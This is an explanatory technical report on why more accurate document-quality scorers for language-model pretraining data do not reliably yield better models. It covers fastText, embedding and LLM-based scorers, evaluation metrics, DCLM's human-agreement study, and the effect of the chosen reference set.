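# Why a more accurate document scorer does not always produce a better pretrained model

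## How documents are scored and how a scorer is judged

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of building a large language model. In this phase, a neural network learns from a body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The text contains trillions of tokens, and developers usually take much of it from automated crawls of the public web. The open-weight model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens.

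Raw web crawls contain a lot of spam, boilerplate and broken formatting. Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers use a classifier or language model, called a scorer, to give each document a number, and they train only on documents that score high enough. Developers can measure a scorer's accuracy by checking it against labels on documents outside its training data, but the most accurate scorer does not always produce the best model. In 2024, DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a large comparison of ways to filter training text, found almost no relation between a scorer's agreement with human judges and the quality of the resulting model.

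### From a web page to a benchmark result

A home-baking blog might have a page titled "Why your sourdough rises". Three paragraphs explain that yeast feeds on the sugars in flour and gives off carbon dioxide, which stretches the dough. A recipe follows, then an advertisement for a stand mixer and forty reader comments.

The developer first needs labels. A judge model, meaning a large language model with written instructions, can provide them for a sample of pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text, reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Suppose the baking page is in such a sample and gets a 3 because the explanation is sound but the recipe and the advertisement distract from it.

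The other way uses a reference set instead of a judge. The developer picks documents presumed good as a group, such as encyclopedia articles or careful answers to questions, and labels all of them positive and a random sample of web pages negative. The baking page would be labeled negative because it came from the crawl, however good it was.

Running the judge model over the whole crawl would cost too much, so the developer trains a small scorer to reproduce the judge's labels and runs it over every document, the vast majority of which have no label. Suppose it gives the baking page a score of 2.7.

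Developers then choose a cutoff. Some fix a score, and others fix a share, such as the top 10% of documents. A cutoff of 2.5 keeps the baking page. Changing the cutoff can greatly change how much data is kept, even when the scores stay the same. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes two public datasets that use the same scores, where a cutoff of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and a cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

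When the model reaches the words "yeast gives off carbon" in training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make "dioxide" more probable. One page changes the weights very little. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the developer tests the model on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. One question might ask which gas makes bread rise. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that filtering the whole training set for educational value raised a 1.71-billion-parameter model's score on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

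### The main kinds of scorer

Of the common scorers, fastText needs the least compute. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a general-purpose text classifier. It has a learned vector for each word and each short run of adjacent words, averages the vectors for everything in the document, and passes the average to a linear classifier. The output is f(BAx), where x holds the normalised counts of words and word runs, A is the table of vectors, B is the classifier and f turns the result into probabilities. The pair "carbon dioxide" can raise the baking page's score, but fastText ignores word order beyond such short runs, so shuffling the page's paragraphs would barely change the score. Training on a billion words takes under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor.

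A classifier on document embeddings uses a pretrained neural network that turns text into vectors, with similar vectors for texts of similar meaning. The developer usually leaves that network unchanged and fits only a small regression on top. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) studied three such scorers, all using the same embedding network with 110 million parameters and a window of 512 tokens. Most of the forty comments on the baking page would fall outside that window and so would not affect the page's score.

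These scorers need more computing power than fastText. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra-FineWeb* that a neural scorer trained on a language model's labels would take about 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs (Nvidia's data-centre chips) to score 15 trillion tokens. They estimate that fastText would take 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU.

A prompted language model can also score pages directly. It takes a page and instructions ("add one point if the page explains a concept clearly") and outputs a number, without any training on labels. It can apply criteria that word counts cannot capture, but it needs so much more compute per page that it is usually used to label a sample for training a scorer that needs less.

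The perplexity filter works differently. It uses a language model trained on trusted text, often a small one, and measures how improbable a document is under that model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token had probability 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Low perplexity means the text resembles the trusted text, so slangy comments would raise the baking page's perplexity. Perplexity is computed without labels, so measuring the accuracy of a filter based on it requires labels from another source.

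### Measures of agreement with labels

To test a scorer, the developer holds back part of the labelled sample and compares the scorer's scores with the labels on those pages. For example, the judge model might have labelled 100 of 1,000 held-out pages educational, and the scorer might keep 80 pages at its cutoff.

| | Labelled educational | Labelled not educational | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scorer keeps | 60 | 20 | 80 |
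| Scorer rejects | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the label, (60 + 880) / 1,000 = 94%. Even a scorer that rejected every page would reach 90%. Precision is the share of kept pages that carry the educational label, 60 / 80 = 75%. Recall is the share of educational pages that the scorer keeps, 60 / 100 = 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 66.7%.

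F1 depends on the class for which it is computed. For the pages to be rejected, the same table gives an F1 of 96.7%. Some software also reports the average over both classes, which here is 81.7%. A published F1 is therefore hard to interpret if the class is not named, because values of 82% and 67% may describe the same scorer.

All of these depend on the cutoff, unlike ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive document scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ROC-AUC can mislead badly when the cutoff is strict. Suppose a scorer ranks 45 of the 900 non-educational pages, all advertising copy, above everything else, followed by all 100 educational pages and then the other 855 non-educational pages. Every educational page outranks 855 of the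 900 negatives, so the ROC-AUC is 0.95, but a developer who keeps the top 45 pages trains only on advertising copy.

Rank correlation suits labels on a scale, such as 0 to 5. It compares the order of documents by score with their order by label. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a document's two ranks and n is the number of documents. If a scorer ranks five pages correctly except for swapping the top two, the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the bottom two instead also gives 0.9, but a developer who keeps only the top-scoring page gets the wrong page only when the top two are swapped.

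Any of these measures can use labels from people instead of a judge model. The calculation is the same, but the result measures agreement with people. If the judge model and the people disagree, a scorer can do well against the judge model's labels and poorly against people's.

### Matching labels and making a better model

A scorer can be judged by how well it reproduces its labels and by whether training on the documents it keeps produces a better model. The measures above address only the first criterion, and this report loosely calls all of them "held-out accuracy". "Downstream quality" means how well the trained model performs on benchmarks or predicts text it has not trained on.

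Held-out accuracy is quick to measure because the labels already exist. The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, an embedding-based scorer, gives figures for 46,867 held-out pages. Wang and colleagues report that a neural scorer processes 2.5 billion tokens per GPU-hour. At that speed, scoring 50,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each takes a little over a minute on one GPU.

Developers can't measure downstream quality by checking scores against labels, because no page has a label for its effect on a model. That effect depends on the other pages in the kept set. A clear explanation of yeast is useful if the training data contains few others, but adds almost nothing if it already contains ten thousand near-copies. So developers have to train one model per kept set, with the same architecture, recipe and number of tokens, and compare the results. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes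 a project that used both kinds of test. The developers picked the version of their scorer with the highest held-out F1, but chose the cutoff based on benchmark results.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours, or nearly 19 hours on 64 GPUs. That is about 60,000 times the compute needed to score the fifty thousand pages. Testing ten scorers at three cutoffs each would take 36,000 H100 hours, and the models would still be small. This makes it tempting to rely on held-out accuracy, but training runs of this size remain a common test. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for example, compares filters by training one-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens.

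### Where accuracy and model quality come apart

A scorer's labels may not measure what improves a pretrained model. The judge model's 3 for the baking page rates its educational value, and a scorer that copied such labels perfectly would still be useless if educational value had nothing to do with benchmark results. This mismatch is easier to see when the labels come from a reference set. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective kept sets. With several reference sets, benchmark accuracy kept rising even though, past a certain point, the models got worse at predicting the reference set's text. The labels supposedly capture resemblance to the reference set, but closer resemblance cannot fully explain those gains.

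Even with a good label, a scoring error changes which pages are kept only if it moves a page across the cutoff. The baking page has a label of 3 and a score of 2.7, so a cutoff of 2.5 still keeps it. If its score were 2.4, an error of only 0.6, it would be removed. A spam page with a label of 0 and a score of 1.4 has more than twice that error but is still removed. Measures that average over all documents combine errors that change the kept set with errors that don't.

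The effect of a scorer's errors also depends on which documents it misjudges. The table of 1,000 pages doesn't show which 40 of the 100 educational pages the scorer missed. If they are a random sample, the kept set is smaller but has roughly the same mixture, whereas if they are the 40 with a chatty tone, the model gets hardly any popular science in that tone. Accuracy is 94% in both cases. Tone does affect real scorers. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, the average score from the FineWeb-Edu scorer rose from 1.19 to 1.49. A breezy baking blog probably scores somewhat lower because of its style.

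Finally, both measurements are noisy. The table's recall of 60% was measured on only 100 educational pages, so its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), about 5 percentage points, and a rival with a true recall of 65% could easily score lower. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points for a model that answers half of them correctly, and random variation between training runs adds to that. The correlation observed between two measurements is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that reflects real differences. If held-out accuracy and downstream quality truly correlate at 0.8, and half the variance in each measurement is noise, the observed correlation will be around 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. With only ten scorers, a correlation of 0.4 is not statistically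 distinguishable from zero.

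## What DCLM found when it compared human agreement with model quality

A year before DCLM, researchers who filter images for training noticed that a capable model can be a mediocre filter. Their experiment is simpler than DCLM's and explains why the DCLM researchers had reason to check whether human agreement tracks model quality.

### An earlier result from image filtering

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures paired with captions. One network turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training pulls the two vectors together for real pairs and pushes them apart for mismatched ones. The trained model can then label a photograph by comparing its vector with those of several captions, such as "a photo of a beagle", and choosing the nearest. Researchers usually compare CLIP models by their accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled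 photographs.

The same CLIP model can also filter image-caption pairs. Many captions on the web have little to do with their picture (a file name, or "click to enlarge"), so a developer computes the similarity between each pair's image and caption vectors and drops the pairs below a threshold. One would expect a CLIP model that recognises images better to filter better too.

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, tested whether more accurate models are better data filters. They had CLIP models of varying ImageNet accuracy each filter the same pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, the image benchmark on which DCLM was modelled. They then trained a new CLIP model on each filtered set, keeping the architecture and amount of training fixed, and measured its ImageNet accuracy. The filter's accuracy did not correlate with the new model's accuracy. One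 filter had 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's model but filtered just as well.

Two of their results show this. When they filtered the training data with OpenAI's CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, the new model reached 28.5% on ImageNet. When they used a filter trained only on Conceptual 12M, a public set of about 12 million pairs with cleaner captions, it reached 28.9%. Without any filter, it reached 17.6%. Both filters therefore helped a lot, and the one trained on far less data was no worse.

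The filter's usefulness did depend on how clean its own training data was. Fang and colleagues started from 10 million Conceptual 12M image-caption pairs and replaced more and more of them with raw web pairs. The filter's ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but with even a small portion of raw data in the mix, the set it kept was only slightly better than unfiltered data. A plausible reason is that every raw pair with a bad caption trains the network to place that picture and caption close together, when a filter has to place them far apart. The network can still learn to recognise beagles from somewhat noisy data, because most captions that mention beagles accompany pictures of beagles.

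A filter's abilities do sometimes seem to matter in the paper. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a filter on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs, then used it to filter a larger pool of 1.28 billion pairs, the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on the filtered data rose from 62.4% to 67.8%. Its average over 38 tasks rose only from 55.0% to 56.0%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet presumably made the filter better at ImageNet too, so the filter and the model improved together, mostly on the benchmark that the fine-tuning targeted.

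*Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports 36.7% on ImageNet from a new training run on the pairs kept by the best of these filters, close to the 37.1% that Fang and colleagues got. The new run used the 119 million pairs still available for download. The result confirms the quality of that one dataset, but it doesn't retest the finding of no correlation.

This experiment is also an imperfect guide to text scorers. Naming the object in a photograph and deciding whether a caption fits it are different tasks, so it isn't very surprising that skill at one fails to predict skill at the other. A text scorer's agreement with human judges is a much closer measure, since the scorer and the judges both rate whether a document is good. If even that measure failed to predict model quality, the result would be harder to dismiss. Fang and colleagues said it was unclear what a suitable proxy for dataset quality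 would be for text.

### Which filters worked best on text

DCLM lets researchers compare ways of selecting training data. It supplies a fixed corpus of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with fixed training recipes and 53 evaluations. With everything else held constant, a difference between two trained models should come from the data and from chance. DCLM's main measure is CORE, the average score on 22 of the evaluations, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result.

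The DCLM researchers first compared several kinds of filter by training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on what each one kept.

| Filter | How it chooses documents | CORE |
|---|---|---:|
| fastText | word counts, trained on a reference set | 30.2 |
| Top-k average logits | how confidently a small language model predicts the text | 29.2 |
| Perplexity | how probable the text is under a small language model | 29.0 |
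| AskLLM | a prompted language model's verdict on the document | 28.6 |
| None | rule-based cleaning only | 27.5 |
| Classifier on embeddings | a linear classifier on a neural network's vectors | 27.2 |
| Semantic deduplication | removes documents with near-identical meaning | 27.1 |
| PageRank | how well other pages link to the document | 26.1 |

FastText came first, even though it mostly ignores word order. The embedding classifier has access to much more of a page's meaning, but it did slightly worse than no filter. AskLLM came fourth, even though it is the closest of these methods to having someone read the page. It prompts a language model to judge whether a document would be useful for training and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

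In their image experiments, Fang and colleagues trained several simple classifiers as filters, with either ImageNet or Conceptual 12M as the positive examples. The best one led to a model that scored 26.6% on ImageNet, below the 28.9% from the CLIP filter. The ranking of filter types therefore did not carry over from images to text, so simple filters are not always better.

The table also mixes several changes at once. A fastText filter and an embedding classifier can differ in their training examples, cutoff and way of representing a page. The CORE figures rank complete recipes, so they don't separate the effects of these differences. They also don't measure the scorers' accuracy, which the DCLM researchers needed human labels to assess.

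### The human study

Sixteen annotators labelled 499 documents for quality, with three annotators per document. Two annotators who labelled the same document agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

The researchers then computed each scorer's ROC-AUC against the human labels. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on roughly the top 15% of documents as ranked by each scorer, so they could compare a scorer's agreement with people to the quality of the resulting model.

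AskLLM agreed with human judgments best, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.82, and the model trained on the documents it selected scored about 28.5 on CORE. Several fastText scorers produced models that scored above 31, although the fastText group agreed with human judgments noticeably less. Human agreement also did not predict model quality within the fastText group, where the scorers behind the best and worst models both had a ROC-AUC near 0.73.

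Human agreement was also a poor predictor of model quality on single benchmarks. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a given passage, R² was below 0.3. This means that a straight line fitted to human agreement left over 70% of the variation in model scores unexplained. The two lines also sloped in opposite directions, so scorers that agreed more with people tended to give better models on one benchmark and worse models on the other.

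A developer who picked the scorer that best matched the human labels would have picked AskLLM, and their model would have scored more than 2.5 points lower on CORE than with several of the fastText scorers.

### Are 499 documents enough?

The first doubt is whether the gap in human agreement is real. A standard approximation gives the sampling error of a ROC-AUC. If A is the measured value, n₁ the number of documents labelled good and n₀ the number labelled bad, then

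$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Suppose that people called half of the 499 documents good. The standard error is then 0.022 for a fastText scorer at 0.73 and 0.019 for AskLLM at 0.82. Treating the two errors as independent, the difference of 0.09 has a standard error of about 0.029, so the gap is roughly three standard errors wide. In fact both scorers ranked the same documents, and a document with a strange label tends to hurt them both, which should make the comparison somewhat sharper than that.

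The evidence would be weaker if people had split the documents unevenly between good and bad. If they had called only one document in five good, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.041 and would be a little over two standard errors. That would still be fairly good evidence that AskLLM agreed with people better than the fastText scorers near 0.73 did.

The sample is much too small to separate the fastText scorers. If the errors of two such scorers correlate at 0.5 because they share the documents, the difference between their ROC-AUCs has a standard error of about 0.022, so a true difference of 0.04 could easily go unnoticed. Detecting a difference of 0.02 at two standard errors would take around 2,500 documents, five times what the annotators labelled. The tie at 0.73 between the best and worst fastText scorers counts against human agreement as a guide to model quality only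 if the two really do agree with people equally well. One may instead be better by a few points, which the sample couldn't show.

### Are the human labels any good?

An agreement rate of 71% sounds low, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. If the labels are evenly split between two classes, the usual correction for chance gives (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reader might suspect that the study failed because its labels were mostly noise.

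A simple model gives an idea of how much noise there was. Assume that each document has a right answer and that every annotator gets it right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A majority of three is wrong when two or three of them err, which happens with probability 3p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ ≈ 0.08. About 41 of the 499 majority labels would be wrong, and nearly all of those would be among the 218 documents on which the annotators split. The 281 unanimous labels would contain only about three mistakes.

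Wrong labels pull every ROC-AUC towards 0.5. If they fall at random with rate e and the classes are even, then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With e = 0.08, a perfect scorer would measure about 0.92. AskLLM's 0.82 would correspond to a true 0.88, and the fastText scorers' 0.73 to a true 0.77 or 0.78. Such noise narrows the gaps between scorers without changing their order, so it cannot have created AskLLM's lead. If anything, cleaner labels would have widened that lead and made the contrast with CORE stronger.

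Under the model, a fourth annotator who was as reliable as the other three and answered only yes or no would score about 0.77 against the majority label. AskLLM scored higher, though it had the advantage of giving graded scores. So AskLLM was about as good at this task as a person, and its weaker CORE result can't be explained by a failure to learn what the annotators wanted.

All of this assumes that errors are independent and occur at equal rates, which the published figures can't test. With three yes-or-no labels per document, a unanimous document has three agreeing pairs out of three and a split document has one. The average pairwise agreement therefore determines the number of unanimous documents, whatever caused the disagreements. The model's prediction of 282 unanimous documents (56.5%) would be close to the 281 the study found whether or not the assumption holds.

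A quite different explanation fits the agreement figures equally well. Perhaps 42% of the documents are clear cases on which everybody agrees, and the other 58% have no right answer, so each annotator in effect flips a coin. Average agreement is again 71%, and annotators are again unanimous on 56.5% of the documents. The best ROC-AUC any scorer could reach would then be only about 0.83. AskLLM would already be practically at that ceiling, leaving even a much better scorer almost no room to increase measured agreement with humans.

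Neither explanation covers mistakes that the annotators share. If all 16 marked down forum threads for poor spelling, they would agree on those threads, and the agreement rate would rise. But if forum threads were good training text, those labels would be misleading. More annotators per document would not help, because averaging removes only the errors on which people differ.

### Are the models' results reliable?

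The measurements of model quality are also noisy. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds will get different CORE scores, and the DCLM researchers acknowledge that they did not explore this variation sufficiently. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 CORE points, a gap of 2.5 points between two single runs is about 3.5 standard errors and almost certainly real. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the same gap is only 1.8 standard errors, which is too small to be confident that the difference is real.

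AskLLM's deficit is still probably real, because several fastText scorers beat it by this much and chance is unlikely to explain all of their leads. Its fourth place in the comparison of filter types, at 28.6, also supports this, though that result may not come from an independent run.

The gap between the best and worst fastText scorers is more doubtful, because the extremes in a group of noisy results differ partly by chance. Among ten runs on equally good data, the best would on average beat the worst by about three standard deviations. Some of the spread in model quality that human agreement failed to explain may therefore be noise unrelated to the scorers.

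Model size seems a smaller worry, since DCLM's small models ranked datasets in much the same order as its larger ones.

The comparison also used only a small number of scorers. An R² of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, and with ten scorers, for example, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about −0.12 to 0.88. The benchmark results are therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to quite a strong one. Opposite slopes on StrategyQA and SQuAD would occur fairly often if both true slopes were near zero. They could also mean that text people like helps a model with one skill and hurts it with another, but there are too few data to tell which explanation is right.

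AskLLM also largely determines the slope of any such line, because its human agreement is far from that of the other scorers, many of which have similar levels of agreement. Without AskLLM, the DCLM researchers would have been comparing fastText scorers with nearly the same human agreement, and differences that small could not predict model quality.

### What follows from the study

In DCLM's comparison, AskLLM almost certainly agreed with human judges better than the fastText scorers did, but several of those scorers very probably led to better models. Human agreement therefore did not rank these scorers correctly by model quality, which is enough to refute the rule "choose whichever scorer agrees best with human judges".

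Accuracy may still matter. The fastText scorers at both ends of the CORE range, and AskLLM, all ranked documents far better than chance, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with a scorer near chance, at 0.55. Reversing a fastText scorer's ranking would give a scorer at 0.27, which would select the documents the annotators liked least and presumably produce a poor model. AskLLM beat rule-based cleaning by about one CORE point in the comparison of filter types. Agreement with people may well matter only up to some level, which would be consistent with the DCLM data.

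The study also didn't vary accuracy while holding everything else constant. AskLLM differs from the fastText scorers in how it represents documents, what it was trained on, and how well it agrees with people. To isolate the effect of accuracy, one would take one kind of scorer with one definition of quality, deliberately make versions that differ in accuracy, and train a model on the documents each version keeps. Without that experiment, we can conclude only that the fastText recipe's advantages outweighed its lower agreement with people, which may still have made the model worse than it would otherwise have been.

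ROC-AUC can also mislead when the cutoff is strict, and the models were trained on only about the top 15% of documents. If the 499 documents were typical of the pool, about 75 of them would have been above the cutoff, and a measured precision of 80% on those 75 would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. AskLLM's lead could have come from separating bad pages from very bad ones, which would be hard to rule out with so few documents near the top.

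Developers still use human labels to evaluate quality classifiers. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which documents the making of an Arabic language model, compares three fastText quality classifiers on a balanced set of documents that people had marked as high or low quality. Such a test can expose a broken classifier, but after DCLM there is much less reason to trust it for choosing between two working classifiers.

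### The diversity hypothesis

The DCLM researchers guess that the cause may be a lack of diversity in the text people select. An annotator sees one document at a time and can't know whether the kept set already holds thousands like it. If people tend to favour a polished, explanatory style, a scorer that matches their judgments will fill the top 15% with it. That would leave too little other text for training the model, even if each choice was defensible on its own.

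The DCLM researchers did not test this explanation. A test would need to measure the variety of each kept set, and ideally compare two sets with equal human agreement but unequal variety. Later work gives the explanation some indirect support. In some of the cases Nait Saada and colleagues examined, a model trained on filtered web text did better than one trained on the high-quality reference set itself, even when the reference set was large enough that running out of data was not the problem. But a reference set and filtered web text differ in many ways besides variety, so this is a hint at most.

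Another problem with the hypothesis is that fastText also scores documents one at a time, and it favours pages whose words resemble a fairly narrow reference set. There is no obvious reason for its top 15% to be more varied than AskLLM's. If it was not, the fastText scorers must have won for some other reason. The most natural candidate is their labels, because resemblance to a well-chosen reference set may be a better guide to which pages improve benchmark scores than a reader's opinion of the page.

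## What the labels stand for

A perfectly accurate scorer is only as useful as its labels. In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran a fairly clean test of how much the choice of labels matters. In one series of runs, they changed only the reference set.

### Four reference sets, one recipe

The researchers trained four fastText scorers, each on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. The negatives were always random web pages. For each scorer, they ranked the same pool and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text from the top 10%.

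| Reference set | Contents | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenHermes 2.5 + ELI5 | instructions with answers, and Reddit questions with their top answer | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3-like mix | Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia articles | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | web pages that Reddit users linked to | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

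MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The last column is rescaled in the same way as CORE.

The choice of reference set mattered more than the cutoff or the features. The best and worst reference sets are 6.3 CORE points apart, while loosening the cutoff from the top 10% to the top 20% lowered the best scorer's result by 2.3 points, and removing word pairs from its features lowered it by one point.

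The model scored 38.3 when trained with the same settings but no fastText filter, so three of the four filters seem to have made it worse. One of those three was built on Wikipedia, probably the first example of good text most people would name. These look like single runs, so small gaps mean little. Training on RefinedWeb, a public dataset cleaned by much the same rules as the pool, gave a score of 36.9, so the GPT-3-like mix may be no worse than using no filter. The Wikipedia and OpenWebText2 filters scored below both figures.

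### Why held-out accuracy can't choose between them

The Wikipedia scorer is tested on telling encyclopedia articles from web pages, and the ELI5 scorer on telling Reddit answers and instructions from web pages. If the first were 95% accurate and the second 90%, we would learn that Wikipedia is easier to recognise, but not which scorer trains the better model with the documents it keeps.

This can be made exact. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best accuracy that any scorer can reach is

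$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the reference set and the crawl, a number from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For a well-trained scorer, then, held-out accuracy mostly measures how unusual the reference set is. A reference set of casino advertisements would also be unusual, and a scorer trained on it would presumably get excellent accuracy.

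Formatting alone can make a reference set easy to recognise. Li and colleagues noticed that 90% of Wikipedia articles contain the heading "See Also" or "References", and they deleted both headings before training. Suppose they had kept the headings, and 2% of ordinary web pages also had one. A scorer that checked only for these headings would correctly classify 90% of the articles and 98% of the web pages, for an accuracy of 94% if the two sets were the same size. Used as a filter, it would select pages that have either heading, regardless of what else they contain.

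Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as a reference set and found that the scorer favoured short documents, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than the crawl's. Matching the lengths of the negative examples to those of the positives removed this preference, but changing the lengths of the positives did not. Held-out accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the held-out positives are also short and a preference for short text helps the scorer classify them correctly.

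A classifier can tell document collections apart even when they have a common origin. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that neural networks can identify which public web dataset a passage came from with surprisingly high accuracy, using small differences in formatting, vocabulary and content. People do poorly at the same task. So a scorer can be very accurate by using differences that no reader would consider relevant to quality.

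*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compares two fastText scorers. One was trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages and was right 99.5% of the time. The other was trained to predict which web pages are closest to those same questions and was right only 75.6% of the time. Yet the model trained on the second scorer's selection averaged 62.3% on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 59.7% for the model trained on the first scorer's selection.

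This is probably because a benchmark question looks nothing like a web page, so the first scorer could tell the two apart by layout and phrasing. Those cues are little use when every candidate is a web page. In the second task both classes were web pages, so the scorer had to rely on something else. The paper offers a similar guess, that the harder task leads to features more useful for selection.

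Mizrahi and colleagues also kept the second set of labels fixed and tried stronger scorers. Accuracy rose from 75.4% with fastText to 79.8% and 82.4% with small language models, while the average benchmark score went from 62.2% to 61.8% and 61.6%. The higher accuracy produced no visible gain, but the benchmark differences could easily be noise, so I wouldn't conclude that it did harm.

Human labels have a related weakness. DCLM gave its annotators, who were graduate students and professors in AI, a list of the evaluation tasks and asked them how useful each document would be for training. The instructions also told them to look for harmful content, such as vulgar language and personal information. A low label could therefore mean either that a document was not useful or that it contained harmful content. A well-informed thread on repairing carburettors might get a low label for its swearing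 and still be good training text. The prompt for AskLLM, the scorer that agreed best with these annotators, listed much the same criteria, which probably explains part of the agreement.

### What a perfect scorer would rank highest

Nait Saada and colleagues worked out what a scorer does when it learns its labels perfectly. Write p_HQ(x) for the probability of document x in the reference set (HQ for "high quality") and p_LQ(x) for its probability in the crawl. With equal numbers of examples from each, the ideal score is the probability that x came from the reference set:

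$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x) + p_{LQ}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+1}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{LQ}(x)}$$

The score rises with the likelihood ratio r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. A document scores well if it is much more common in the reference set than in the crawl, even if it is not typical of the reference set.

Suppose plain explanatory prose makes up 30% of a reference set and 15% of the crawl. Its ratio is 2 and its score is 0.67. Numbered step-by-step answers make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl, so their ratio is 10 and their score is 0.91. The perfect scorer ranks the step-by-step answers above the prose, even though the prose is thirty times as common in the reference set. A cutoff of 0.8 would remove all of the prose.

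This explains the odd result from the first section, in which stricter filtering improved benchmark accuracy while the models got worse at predicting the reference set. If a model matched its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set would be

$$H(D_{HQ}) + \mathrm{KL}(D_{HQ}\,\|\,D_{kept})$$

The first term is the entropy of the reference set, which the filter can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the kept set matches the reference set less well, and grows especially fast when the kept set lacks something common in the reference set, like the prose in the example. As the cutoff tightened, the measured loss first fell and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy web text, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The benchmark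 in these runs was ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions.

To see where the loss came from, the researchers split KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by the scorer's scores. As the filter got stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top-scoring tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth, and the U is the average of these opposite trends.

The top tenth also lay closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. When the researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that tenth, its ARC-Easy accuracy improved, but fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not improve it. They conclude that the scorer filters the reference set as well as the crawl, and that the parts it filters out are probably of lower quality because they resemble noisy web text. They have good evidence for the first conclusion but weaker evidence for the second, because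 text can be far from ARC-Easy without being of low quality.

A comparison with importance sampling supports the account. That method groups the crawl into clusters and draws from them in the proportions found in the reference set, so it directly tries to match that set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than classifier filtering did, but scored worse on the benchmark, ARC-Easy. When ARC-Easy was also the reference set, importance sampling produced models that both predicted it better and scored higher on it.

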